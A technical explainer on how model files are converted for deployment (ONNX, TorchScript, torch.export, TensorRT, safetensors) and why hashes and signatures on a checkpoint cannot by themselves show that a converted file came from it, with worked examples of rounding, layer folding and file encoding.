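# Model file formats for deployment (ONNX, TorchScript, TensorRT) and how conversion affects what can be verified

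## How a trained model becomes a deployed file, and what a hash can prove

A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. Deployment means getting the finished model to run where it will be used, such as on a phone, on a server or in a car. The deployed file is rarely the one that training produced. Engineers export the model from the training software, rewrite its calculations, compile it for a particular chip and often store its weights in fewer bits. Each of these steps is a conversion, which takes one model file and produces another.

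Three formats are commonly used for deployment. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format that many training frameworks can write and many other programs can run. TorchScript is an older format from PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and stores a model together with its program. TensorRT is NVIDIA's compiler for its own graphics processors (GPUs), and its output runs only on them.

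Conversion makes it harder to check where a model came from. A developer can cryptographically sign a checkpoint, the file or files that hold the weights as training left them, and anyone can later confirm that it is unchanged. But the deployed file is usually a different one, and the checkpoint's signature alone doesn't show whether the deployed file was converted from that checkpoint.

### From checkpoint to engine

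*Export a PyTorch model to ONNX* (Wang, Chu and Crepaldi, 2023) uses an image classifier small enough to follow in full. It takes a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale picture and returns ten scores, one per category. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture, and three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Together, these layers have 61,706 parameters.

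In PyTorch, the usual checkpoint is a dictionary that maps names to arrays of numbers. For this classifier it has ten entries, a weight array and a bias array (the constants that a layer adds to its sums) for each of the five layers. Together they hold 61,706 numbers. The dictionary covers only layers with learned numbers or stored statistics (Inkawhich, 2018, *Saving and Loading Models*). The model's Python code defines the order of the layers and the simple operations between them. The checkpoint does not include that code, so it is not enough on its own to run the model.

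PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025) describes an exporter that captures a model's computation graph, meaning its operations and the connections between them, and translates it into ONNX. Another program can then run the model without the Python code. The exporter also optimises the graph by default, and it always performs constant folding, which means it computes any part of the calculation that does not depend on the input and stores the result in place of the steps.

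Wang and colleagues load the exported file into ONNX Runtime, a program (or "runtime") that executes ONNX models. They feed one random picture to the original model and the exported one and confirm that the ten scores agree within a small tolerance. This test would expose a missing layer or a scrambled array, but it is weak evidence that the scores would agree on other pictures.

Deployment on an NVIDIA GPU usually involves one more step, compiling the model into a TensorRT engine, also called a plan file. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* shows this for a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, starting from an ONNX file. TensorRT's builder picks the fastest available kernel (a low-level GPU function) for each layer. According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT Capabilities*, the builder also deletes computations that have no effect on the output, folds constants, and reorders and combines operations. A separate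 TensorRT runtime then loads and executes the engine. By default, the engine is tied to the TensorRT version and the GPU that produced it.

A TensorRT engine contains the graph, compiled GPU code and references to any plugins, so it is closer to a compiled program than to a table of weights. A reviewer cannot compare it directly with the original PyTorch checkpoint. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source amounts to running untrusted native code.

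### What hashes and signatures establish

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Identical files always give the same hash, while changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Designers of a good hash function aim to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. To sign a file digitally, the developer signs its hash with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, and a successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

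A training record is a signed statement of how a model was trained. It includes the hash of the resulting checkpoint file, so the signature establishes who made the statement and which checkpoint it concerns, but not whether the statement is true.

Suppose the developer of the small classifier signs its checkpoint and a customer runs the TensorRT engine. The engine's hash will not match the signed one because the engine is a different file, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. But an engine built from someone else's weights would fail the same check, so the customer cannot use the hash to tell whether the engine came from the signed checkpoint.

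When whoever converts a model signs the result, the signature proves who issued the file, but not that it was made from the weights the developer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026) make this point in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* about language models, where the developer signs full-precision weights and someone else usually publishes the compressed file that people download. A dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a tampered file. NVIDIA's advice to build engines on a trusted machine and send them over a signed, integrity-checked channel has the same limit. The advice is good and protects the engine in transit, but following it does not connect the engine to a checkpoint.

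Two model files can also have different hashes when their weights are identical. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a checkpoint as an uncompressed ZIP archive that holds the weights, a description of the saved object, the machine's byte order, a version number and some padding. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Why does the hash value of models change everytime I save it?*, a user loaded one checkpoint twice, saved each copy straight away, and found that the original and the two copies had three different hashes, although the weights had not changed. PyTorch's *Ensure torch.save() deterministic output*, a code change written to fix the problem, attributes it to an internal identifier that PyTorch gave each array in the file and that changed between runs.

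A matching hash verifies only the bytes of the hashed file, which may not include the whole model or determine exactly what runs. PyTorch's exporter can write the weights of an ONNX model to a separate data file, which a hash of the main file alone does not cover. ONNX Runtime can rewrite the graph each time it opens a model, so the operations that execute may differ from those in the hashed file. TensorRT users can build engines whose weights an application may replace later.

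### Four senses of "the same model"

Much of the confusion about converted models comes from the word "same", which covers at least four different relations between two files.

| Sense | What must agree | How someone would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Same bytes | Every bit of the two files | Compare hashes |
| Same weight values | Every weight, whatever container holds it | Load both files and compare the arrays |
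| Same function in exact arithmetic | The output for every input, if computers never rounded | Algebra on the two graphs and their weights |
| Same answers on tested inputs | The outputs, or just the final category, on a chosen set of inputs | Run both models |

A hash checks only the first sense. If two complete files match byte for byte, their weights match too, but files with matching weights can still differ, as the forum user found. Hashing the weight arrays alone, in a fixed order and without the ZIP archive around them, would give the same result for a re-saved checkpoint, but not after a conversion that alters even one weight.

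Identical checkpoints do not guarantee identical functions, because a checkpoint leaves out the code. Two people could load the same signed weights into models that apply different operations between the layers. The same weights can also give inconsistent results if someone forgets to switch some layers from training mode to evaluation mode before use, as Inkawhich warns.

Running the models is the most practical check, but it gives the weakest guarantee. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes equal scores from equal categories, and agreement on all inputs from agreement on a sample. For the small classifier, the ten scores on one picture put only ten conditions on 61,706 parameters, and a great many different sets of parameters would produce the same scores.

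### Rounding a single weight

The simplest way for a conversion to change a file's hash is to store the same weight in fewer bits. Most checkpoints use the 32-bit floating-point format FP32, which Chen and colleagues describe as having 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the scale of the number) and 23 for the fraction. Binary fractions cannot express a weight of 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express a third, so the computer stores the nearest available number, about 0.1000000015. Its 32 bits are 3DCCCCCD in hexadecimal.

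The 16-bit format bf16, which TensorRT supports, keeps the sign and all 8 exponent bits but only 7 bits of the fraction. To convert the weight 3DCCCCCD, software drops the last four hexadecimal digits, CCCD, and rounds. CCCD is above the halfway point, 8000, so 3DCC rounds up to 3DCD. The new weight is 0.10009765625, about 0.1 per cent too large.

After this small change, the models are no longer the same in any of the first three senses. The bytes differ, the weight values differ, and because 0.10009765625x is not 0.1x, the function differs in exact arithmetic. The classifier may well still give the same answers on every picture anyone tries.

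Nobody can undo the rounding either, because 65,535 different FP32 numbers all become 3DCD under the usual rule (round to the nearest value, and on a tie choose the one whose last bit is zero). Converting 3DCD back to 32 bits gives 3DCD0000, not 3DCCCCCD. But if rounding is the only change, an honest conversion has only one possible result. A person who holds the signed checkpoint can therefore round every weight by the same rule and see whether the results match the deployed ones.

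### The order of addition

Computers also round during the calculation, and here the outputs can change while the weights stay fixed. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, because 100,000,001 does not exist in the format and the nearest number that does is the one already there. So

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

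in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic these are the same sum. The effect is much smaller inside a model, because the terms rarely differ so much in size, but it can occur throughout the model. In the small classifier, each output of the first fully connected layer adds up 400 products. A processor can add them from left to right, or split them into groups and combine the subtotals. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* says that different implementations of a layer use different orders of operations, which causes small differences in the output, and that the effect on the final result is usually very small.

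In the classifier run that Wang and colleagues print, the two highest scores are about 0.0971 and 0.0927. Rounding differences in a model this size appear several decimal places further down, so reordering the sums is unlikely to change which class scores highest for that picture. It could change the result for a picture whose top two scores agreed to seven digits.

A matching hash shows that two machines have bit-identical files, but it doesn't guarantee that they will produce the same scores. A hash covers only the file, and the machines' runtimes may add numbers in different orders.

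### Folding batch normalisation into the layer before it

Rounding keeps each weight close to its original value, but converters also make correct changes that replace weights with quite different numbers. The standard example involves batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the previous layer's output. It subtracts a mean μ, divides by √(σ²+ε), where σ² is a variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. During training, μ and σ² come from the batch of examples being processed, but afterwards they are fixed numbers in the checkpoint.

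Suppose that the classifier had such a layer after its first convolution. For a single weight w and bias b, the convolution computes wx + b, and batch normalisation turns this into

γ(wx + b − μ)/√(σ²+ε) + β.

Collecting the terms that multiply x, and then those that do not, gives a single layer w'x + b' with

w' = γw/√(σ²+ε)

b' = β + γ(b − μ)/√(σ²+ε).

The batch-normalisation layer is now redundant, and deleting it saves time. For example, if w = 0.5, b = 0.1, γ = 1.2, β = 0.3, μ = 0.2 and √(σ²+ε) = 0.5, then w' = 1.2 × 0.5/0.5 = 1.2 and b' = 0.3 + 1.2 × (0.1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.06. At x = 1, the original convolution gives 0.6, and batch normalisation turns this into 1.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5 + 0.3 = 1.26. The folded layer gives the same result, 1.2 + 0.06 = 1.26.

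This is routine. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.fuse_conv_bn_weights* documents a function that takes the seven ingredients and returns one weight array and one bias array. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* describes doing the same to ONNX files and removing the batch-normalisation step from the graph. TensorRT merges a convolution with a following scaling layer by adjusting the convolution's weights, and NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog* states that such mergers "preserve the same overall behavior". Chen and colleagues show a similar case in which Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, replaced ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2.

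Folding destroys information. Six numbers went in and two came out, and many other sets of six would have produced the same two:

| w | b | γ | β | μ | √(σ²+ε) | w' | b' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| −2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

One can choose any nonzero w, any b and μ, and any positive value for the square root, then solve for a γ and β that give 1.2 and 0.06. The folded layer therefore doesn't even reveal whether the signed weight was positive or negative. A real filter reveals slightly more, because folding multiplies all 25 weights of one filter in the classifier's first layer by the same factor, which preserves their ratios up to rounding. Their original scale and the separate values of the bias and the batch-normalisation numbers can't be recovered from the folded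 layer.

To connect the folded file to the signed checkpoint, a verifier must therefore start from the checkpoint, repeat the folding and compare the result with the deployed file. Liu and Tsai similarly argue that a compressed language model file can be linked to its source only by recomputing the file from that source.

Even in this tiny case, the checkpoint does not contain everything the formula needs. PyTorch lists γ, β, the mean, the variance and a count of batches in a batch-normalisation layer's saved state, but not ε, which is part of the model's code. A developer who signs only the checkpoint therefore leaves ε, one of the inputs to the conversion, unsigned.

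The other obstacle is rounding, which already affects the worked example. With every step rounded to FP32 in the order written, the original two layers give 1.2600001 at x = 1 and the folded layer gives 1.26, a difference of one in the last bit. The stored bias can also vary. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmcv.cnn.utils.fuse_conv_bn*, from a popular computer-vision library, computes the factor γ/√(σ²+ε), multiplies b − μ by it and adds β. If the processor rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, the bias in the example is 3D75C290 in hexadecimal. Many processors can also do both operations in one instruction with a single rounding at the end, which gives 3D75C28F. Both are valid results of the same formula applied to the same checkpoint, but the files that contain them have unrelated hashes. Which one is produced can depend on a compiler setting, known as floating-point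 contraction, that Liu and Tsai found missing from the published descriptions of the compressed models they tried to rebuild.

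## What TorchScript and torch.export save from a PyTorch model

A checkpoint leaves out the model's code, so people can load it into the wrong model without seeing an error. PyTorch's *torch.export*, which documents an early version of the exporter PyTorch now recommends, uses a small image model as an example. The model's convolutional layer applies sixteen filters to a colour picture, the next steps add a second array and set negative values to zero, and a pooling layer keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 block. The checkpoint contains only the convolution's two arrays, which hold 448 numbers in total. If someone rewrites the code from memory and makes the pooling layer average each block, the arrays still load and the output still has the right shape, but a block of eight zeros and a nine gives 1 instead of 9.

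A file that fixes the model's behaviour must store these steps as well as the weights. PyTorch developers can capture the steps in three ways. Tracing and scripting both produce TorchScript files, while torch.export produces a newer file type, .pt2.

### Capturing a function with a branch

The same documentation contains a function simple enough to capture by hand:

f(x) = x + 1 if x has more than five rows, and x − 1 otherwise.

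It has no weights, so its checkpoint would be empty.

To trace the function, a developer calls torch.jit.trace with an example input. PyTorch runs the function once and records the operations on arrays. If the example has ten rows, Python checks the condition, takes the first branch and adds 1. The tracer records the addition but not the if-statement, which is ordinary Python. Given three rows of 0.5, the original function returns −0.5 in every row and the traced one returns 1.5.

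If the example had three rows, the traced function would always subtract 1 instead. Two people can therefore trace the same code with the same weights and get different programs. Anyone who wants to repeat the conversion needs to know which example the developer used.

Tracing also records a constant wherever the code reads a value out of an array as a Python number. Suppose a function reads the largest element of its input as a Python number, then divides the input by it. Tracing the function on (1, 2, 4) produces a version that always divides by 4. On (1, 2, 8), the original returns (0.125, 0.25, 1), but the traced version returns (0.25, 0.5, 2).

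The tracer prints a warning in both cases, but the saved file doesn't include it. By default, the tracer also runs the new program and compares its output with the original's. This check uses the same example input as the trace, so it doesn't detect the missing branch.

Scripting avoids the problem by compiling the source code. The developer calls torch.jit.script, which needs no example input, and the resulting program contains the condition and both branches of f. But TorchScript supports only part of the Python language, so developers often have to rewrite a model before it will compile. They can also mix the two methods with PyTorch's script_if_tracing function, which compiles a chosen piece of code when the tracer reaches it. A TorchScript file may therefore contain some branches and lack others, and a reader can't tell which from the file type alone.

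torch.export also uses example inputs, but it records the conditions under which the captured graph is valid. For f and an example with ten rows and two columns, PyTorch prints a graph with a single addition and an input of exactly that shape. The graph is correct for every input that meets the condition, because such an input would never reach the other branch. Three rows fall outside it, so a program that checks the condition will reject them. A program that runs the graph without checking would still return 1.5 where the original returns −0.5.

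Developers can instead declare that a dimension may vary. In one documentation example, two inputs share a variable batch size (the number of items the model processes together). The exported program records that the two sizes must be equal and at least 2. The lower limit comes from how the exporter treats 0 and 1. The program may still work for those sizes, so the recorded conditions can be stricter than necessary.

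If the number of rows in f may vary, the exporter can no longer choose a branch and stops with an error. The developer then has to narrow the allowed range or rewrite the if-statement with torch.cond, which puts both branches into the graph. Conditions that depend on the values in an array must also be rewritten with torch.cond. In version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) added torch.switch for choices between more than two branches. The release also has an experimental way to declare variable dimensions that prevents the compiler from fixing the batch size to the example's without warning.

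Python numbers can still become constants. Another function in the early documentation takes an array and two whole numbers, and adds the first number to the array the second number of times. Exporting it with the example values 1 and 3 produces a graph that adds 1 three times, and no operation uses the two number inputs. With 2 and 5, the original function would add 10, but the operations in the graph still add 3. PyTorch described this behaviour as likely to change, so anyone repeating an old export should use the same version of the exporter.

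The guarantee also depends on "strict" mode. In the early version, the exporter skipped the checks on its assumptions if a developer turned this mode off. It wrote the file the same way in either mode, so nobody could tell from the format whether the checks had run. Version 2.14 still has strict and non-strict modes. A signed record of an export should therefore include the mode, the PyTorch version and the example inputs, along with the code and the checkpoint.

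### Inside the archives

A TorchScript file is a ZIP archive, like an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint. It contains the model's code as Python-like text, the constants the code uses, a description of the model object, the weights and a version number. Anyone can unzip it and read the code. In the traced version of f, a reader would find only an addition and would need the original source to discover that a branch was missing.

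The newer exporter, torch.export, produces an ExportedProgram, which contains a graph, the weights and buffers, and metadata. Buffers are stored arrays that the optimiser does not update, such as the running mean and variance in batch normalisation. Developers usually save the program as a .pt2 file, which is also a ZIP archive. PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025) describes its contents, most of which are separate files that a verifier could hash one by one.

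| Part of the .pt2 archive | Contents | What a separate hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The raw bytes of one weight array or buffer per file | The numbers, but not their names or shapes |
| Weights configuration | The description of each array, and which file belongs to which name | How the numbers fit into the model |
| Constants | Fixed arrays from the code, buffers that a checkpoint omits, and custom objects | Values that a checkpoint's hash misses |
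| Model definition | The graph and its metadata | The operations and their settings |
| Compiled files (optional) | C++ source code, a compiled library and GPU kernels | The code for one kind of processor |
| Sample inputs (optional) | The inputs that the developer used for the export | The example |

A verifier can compare the weight files directly with a signed checkpoint. In the image model, the exported graph takes the convolution's weights and biases as inputs and keeps a list of their original names. The export doesn't need to fold or round them, so a verifier can load the checkpoint, look up each name in the archive's configuration file and check that the numbers match exactly. The configuration file also needs checking, because swapping the names of two arrays with the same shape would change the model's behavior without changing the hash of any weight file.

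The model definition includes settings that a checkpoint leaves out. For the image model, the graph records the kind of pooling and the one-pixel border that the convolution adds around the picture. In a model with batch normalisation, it would also include the constant ε.

A hash of the graph is less stable than a hash of the weights, because the graph's metadata can include stack traces from the developer's code. Python stack traces normally contain file paths and line numbers, so moving the source code to another folder could change the hash without changing any operation. A verifier who repeats an export would do better to strip the metadata from both graphs and compare the operations.

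The compiled files are harder to check. PyTorch's ahead-of-time compiler, AOTInductor, can add a separate set of them for each type of processor. If an application runs the compiled library, a matching graph elsewhere in the archive is not evidence that the library was compiled from that graph. PyTorch 2.14 also lets an application supply weights from its own memory when it starts a compiled model, which then skips the weights it would otherwise load. In that case, even a valid signature on the whole archive doesn't show which weights the model used.

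The archive includes a hash, serialization_id, which is for verification, according to the specification. It may help detect accidental damage, but an attacker can rewrite the archive and the identifier together. To detect deliberate changes, the verifier needs a hash or signature from a trusted source outside the file. One archive can hold several models, so the signed record should name the model as well as the file.

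### Pickle and safetensors

PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls. An attacker can write a file that looks like a checkpoint but runs a command on the user's computer as it loads. A user therefore has to check the file's signature before loading it.

PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made loading safer by limiting what torch.load accepts by default to arrays, simple Python values and a limited set of approved types (PyTorch, 2025). Users can still turn this restriction off by setting weights_only to False, as some do to load older files that contain a whole Python model object, but this is safe only if they trust the file's source.

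The code around the weights can be dangerous too. Before PyTorch 2.11, torch.hub.load by default downloaded and ran a model's code from an untrusted repository with only a warning. Since 2.11, it asks the user for confirmation first by default.

Safetensors files store a model's weights without a program. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the company, which hosts a large public collection of models, created the format to share weights that could not execute code. Each file starts with a short header in JSON, a plain-text data format, that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The raw numbers follow the header. Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) presents preventing arbitrary code execution as one of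 the format's main benefits. PyTorch 2.13 and later can open safetensors files with torch.load.

Safetensors makes weights safer to load, but like a checkpoint, it doesn't fully determine the model's behaviour. The header can also hold free-text notes, and editing one changes the file's hash.

A .pt2 file does not offer the same protection against malicious code. Its sample inputs use PyTorch's pickle-based format, and its compiled library is native code. TorchScript files contain programs by design. As with any other software, users should run either kind of file only if they trust the supplier.

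### Old TorchScript files

PyTorch developers are moving away from TorchScript. The July 2025 version of the format's reference page, PyTorch's *TorchScript* (2018), directed readers to torch.export. Python 3.14 then changed how it handles annotations, which give the types of values in source code. According to PyTorch's *Torch.compile support for Python 3.14 completed*, this broke TorchScript, so the developers skipped its unit tests and added a warning for anyone using it with Python 3.14 or later.

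PyTorch (2026) formally deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10, released on 21 January 2026, and recommended torch.export instead. According to the release notes, TorchScript is not guaranteed to work in Python 3.14. Version 2.11 removed an option that let PyTorch's ONNX exporter fall back on TorchScript. Version 2.14, released in September, made the deprecation warnings visible and kept TorchScript out of PyTorch's import paths.

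TorchScript does not appear to have a published removal date. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.15 on 28 October, and the headline changes do not include TorchScript's removal. On 4 December, *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reported that contributors had closed more than 3,000 issues in a month and reduced the TorchScript backlog. Developers can close an issue without fixing it, so this number is weak evidence that old files will keep working. PyTorch plans to release version 2.16 before the end of the year.

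Even if PyTorch removes TorchScript, people can still check signatures on old files, because hashing a file requires only its bytes. They can also unzip each archive, read the code and compare the stored weights with a signed checkpoint.

Running an old file will be harder. It will need a version of PyTorch that includes TorchScript, a compatible version of Python and possibly an older GPU. PyTorch can also drop support for hardware. Version 2.11 dropped NVIDIA's Volta GPUs from its builds for CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming platform) 12.8 and 12.9, although its CUDA 12.6 builds still supported them. An organisation that expects to answer questions about a model years later should therefore archive and sign the matching PyTorch and Python installers along with the model. It should also keep some test inputs with their original outputs, and allow for small rounding differences if it reruns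 them on another processor.

Exporting the model again with torch.export would remove the dependence on TorchScript, but someone would then have to show that the new file matches the old one. A debugging tool in PyTorch 2.10 can help compare versions of a model. It hashes the inputs and outputs of each operation as the model runs, and according to PyTorch, the first mismatch is often at the operation that behaves differently. Each comparison covers only the input the developer chose.

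The best source for a new export is the original Python code, but the result may differ from the archived file because it corrects an error in that file. Suppose an organisation deployed f after tracing it with a ten-row example, and later exported it correctly with both branches. For three rows of 0.5, the new file returns −0.5 and the old one returns 1.5. The developer intended −0.5, but an investigator who wants to know what the deployed model did needs the old file's result.

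## What an ONNX file fixes and what it leaves open

TorchScript and torch.export keep a model within PyTorch's software. An ONNX file lets other programs run the model, so it has to describe every operation in terms that all those programs share.

A very small model is enough to show what an ONNX file contains. The model multiplies its input by 1.2 and then adds 0.06, computing y = 1.2x + 0.06, the folded layer from the batch-normalisation example.

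| Part of the file | In this model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 13 | How to read the file |
| Operator sets | The standard set, version 25 | Which definitions of the operators apply |
| Nodes | Mul, then Add | The operations |
| Initializers | w = 1.2 and b = 0.06 | The stored weights |
| Inputs and outputs | x and y, with their types and shapes | How an application uses the model |
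| Metadata | The exporter's name and version, notes, author, licence | Information for people and tools |

The names of inputs and outputs connect the nodes. Mul takes x and w and produces t, and Add takes t and b and produces y. Under ONNX's specification, each node must come after the nodes whose results it uses. A node can also have a name of its own, but only for diagnostics.

A check that covers only the initializers can miss some of the weights, because nodes can also hold constants as attributes. According to the specification, these are often coefficients from training. If the file also lists the initializer w as an input, its value of 1.2 is only a default, and the runtime may let an application supply another value each time the model runs. A developer who wants the model to run with the signed weights should keep them out of the input list.

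### What the version numbers settle

The ONNX file format and its operators have separate version numbers. ONNX's *API Reference* gives format version 14 and operator set 28 for ONNX 1.23.0. Old files keep their old numbers, and the operator set number determines what each operator means.

Once ONNX publishes an operator as stable, its meaning must not change. An improved Mul would get a new definition in a later operator set, and files that import set 25 would still refer to the old one. ONNX's versioning rules require a new version even for an added optional setting whose default value leaves the behaviour unchanged.

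As an exception, the rules let ONNX reword an ambiguous definition to match what most implementations already do, without assigning a new version number. Integer division, for example, was ambiguous for negative numbers. Dividing −7 by 2 gives −3 if a program drops the fraction and −4 if it rounds down. The release notes for ONNX 1.21 list a fix that settles on dropping the fraction, and LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts ONNX, described the change as resolving a long-standing ambiguity.

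ONNX 1.22 corrected the order of two steps in Attention, the operator a language model uses to weigh earlier words. One step masks words that the model must not use, typically by setting their scores to minus infinity. The other caps the scores by replacing each score s with c × tanh(s/c), which lies between −c and c. The corrected definition applies the cap first. If the mask came first, the cap would raise a masked score from minus infinity to −c. With c = 2 and one permitted word whose score is 0, the masked word would get about 12 per cent of the weight instead of none. With c = 50, the error would be too small to matter. A record of a conversion should therefore name the runtime and its version as well as the operator set.

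### What a runtime may choose

ONNX specifies what each operator should compute and leaves the implementation to the runtime. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that these specifications are too loose for formal proofs. They found that ONNX's documentation described convolution in a single sentence, with no proper mathematical definition, and referred readers to other software, such as PyTorch, for details of several operators.

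ONNX also leaves out the order of floating-point operations. A runtime can compute a convolution in several ways that agree in exact arithmetic but round differently. For a filter with three weights g₀, g₁ and g₂, and inputs d₀, d₁ and d₂, the direct method computes

d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂.

The Winograd method, which saves multiplications when it computes neighbouring outputs together, gets the same output from

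(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the direct formula again, but a computer rounds different intermediate results for each version. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work in which the choice of convolution method on a GPU was not deterministic. They add that PyTorch has ways to keep such choices constant but ONNX Runtime does not. The same ONNX file can therefore give slightly different outputs on the same machine, although the specification says that a model without random operations should always return the same output for the same input.

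Runtimes also differ in how much of the standard they support. On ONNX's *backend scoreboard* in May 2026, ONNX Runtime 1.25.1 scored 85.00 per cent on ONNX's own unit tests, and a smaller runtime called tract scored 33.17 per cent. Tract supported only 109 of 201 operators, so much of its shortfall probably comes from missing features rather than wrong answers.

A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), the group will refine the formal meaning of the operators. *W03.3 SONNX*, a talk at the 2026 DATE conference on electronic design, covered the group's first results. A precise definition would help a reviewer decide whether a runtime's output is acceptable, but it would guarantee identical outputs across runtimes only if it also fixed the rounding and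 the order of addition.

An ONNX file leaves more open when the model uses custom operators. For example, a company can define an operator called FastConv in its own operator set, com.acme, and use it in a model. The file then contains the operator's name and version, but the code that implements it is in a separate library. Replacing that library could change the model's outputs without changing the ONNX file. A developer can avoid some custom operators by writing them as functions, which are defined in the model file using simpler operators. But a runtime may still use its own optimised version of the function.

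### Equal models with unequal hashes

ONNX files use Protocol Buffers (Protobuf), Google's format for packing structured data into bytes. *Protobuf format applied to ONNX*, part of the documentation for the alternative ONNX reader onnx_light, describes a file as a series of fields. Each field starts with a tag equal to 8 times the field's number plus a code for the type of data. Readers must accept the fields in any order.

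The weight w, stored as an array with one element, can take any of these forms:

| How the program writes the array | Bytes in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| Shape, number type, name, raw data | 08 01 10 01 42 01 77 4A 04 9A 99 99 3F |
| Name first | 42 01 77 08 01 10 01 4A 04 9A 99 99 3F |
| Shape as a packed list | 0A 01 01 10 01 42 01 77 4A 04 9A 99 99 3F |
| Value as a list of floats instead of raw data | 08 01 10 01 22 04 9A 99 99 3F 42 01 77 |

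In the first row, 08 01 is the shape, a single dimension of length 1. The bytes 10 01 mean 32-bit floating point. 42 01 introduces a one-letter name, and 77 is the letter w. 4A 04 introduces four bytes of raw data that encode 1.2 with the lowest byte first. All four rows describe the same array, but each has a different hash. Reordering the four fields alone gives 24 versions of the first row.

Most programs write the fields in a consistent order, so two exports of the same model on one machine may well match byte for byte. But Protobuf's *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* warns that the bytes can change when someone updates the library, edits the application or builds it with different settings. Protobuf's developers scramble the field order in some configurations so that nobody relies on that order. The output of Protobuf's "deterministic" mode can change for the same reasons as the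 default output.

The developers say they could not guarantee a single standard encoding even if they wanted to. An old program opening a newer file may find fields it doesn't recognise. Raw bytes and nested structures share a type code, so the program can't tell whether an unfamiliar field contains further fields that need sorting.

Other differences survive any tidying of the encoding. These changes to the small model all alter the file's hash, and none of them affects y:

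- naming the Mul node "multiply_1"
- renaming the intermediate result t, in both nodes
- listing b before w among the initializers, whose order has no meaning in ONNX
- recording a newer exporter version in the metadata.

A hash is still a good way to confirm that nobody has changed a signed ONNX file. It works less well for checking a new export of the same model, because an honest export can produce a different hash for any of these reasons.

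### Weights outside the main file

Conversely, the main file's hash can stay the same while the model changes if the weights are in a separate file. Large models need a separate file because the standard Protobuf library can't handle a single message of more than 2 GB. For each external array, the main file stores the name of the data file and, optionally, the array's position, its length and a checksum. ONNX's *External Data* defines the checksum as the SHA-1 hash of the data file.

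Small models can use external files too. ONNX's Python library stores weights externally only if the developer asks it to. By default, it then moves out every array whose data takes up at least 1,024 bytes in memory. In the small image classifier from the PyTorch tutorial, four of the ten arrays are large enough, and they hold 61,320 of the 61,706 numbers. If they were moved out, a hash of the main file would cover less than 1 per cent of the weights.

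*ONNX External Data*, a user's page on Hugging Face, describes a simple test of this weakness. The model had two weights, −1 and 1, in an external file. The user swapped them and left the main file alone. The main file's hash stayed the same, ONNX's checker accepted both versions, and the model's answers flipped in all 15 runs without a warning. This is one person's experiment on a toy model, but the result follows directly from how the format works.

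That file had no checksum, and adding one would not have been enough, because ONNX's Python library reads the checksum when it loads an array but never compares it with the data. The library also removes the checksum when it saves external data. If the developer doesn't name the external data file, the library generates a random name and writes it into the main file, so saving the same model twice gives two main files with different hashes.

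ONNX's *External Data Security* lists the attacks that the library tries to stop. A malicious model could point to a private file elsewhere on the computer, or specify an enormous data length to exhaust the memory. The library blocks both, but if an attacker overwrites the real weight file with another of the same size, the replacement passes every listed check. The project's draft security case (ONNX (2026)) does not cover runtimes such as ONNX Runtime.

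The remedy is to hash every file the model uses and sign the list of hashes, called a manifest. The verifier must then check the external files before the runtime opens them, and make sure nobody can change them between the check and the load.

### Hashing the contents

A manifest protects a particular set of files, but re-saving any of them breaks the match. To compare the contents, a verifier can hash each array of weights separately in a fixed order. These hashes don't depend on the encoding, the external file's name or any padding between the arrays.

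Each hash needs to cover the number type, shape and name as well as the numbers. The bytes 9A 99 99 3F are 1.2 as a floating-point number and 1,067,030,938 as an integer. A 2 by 3 array and a 3 by 2 array can contain the same six numbers in the same order. Without the names, someone could swap w and b in the small model and keep the same set of hashes. The model would then compute 0.06x + 1.2. A test at x = 1 would also miss the swap because the result is still 1.26, but at x = 2 the result is 1.32 instead of 2.46.

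Gan and Ghodsi (2025) address the same problem in *Sentry*, which hashes models on the GPU as they load, up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. It can hash each layer as well as the whole model, so a user can confirm that later training left certain layers unchanged. One of its methods hashes blocks of data separately and adds the results, discarding any carry. Because addition gives the same total in any order, the system includes each block's position in its hash so that rearranging the blocks changes the total.

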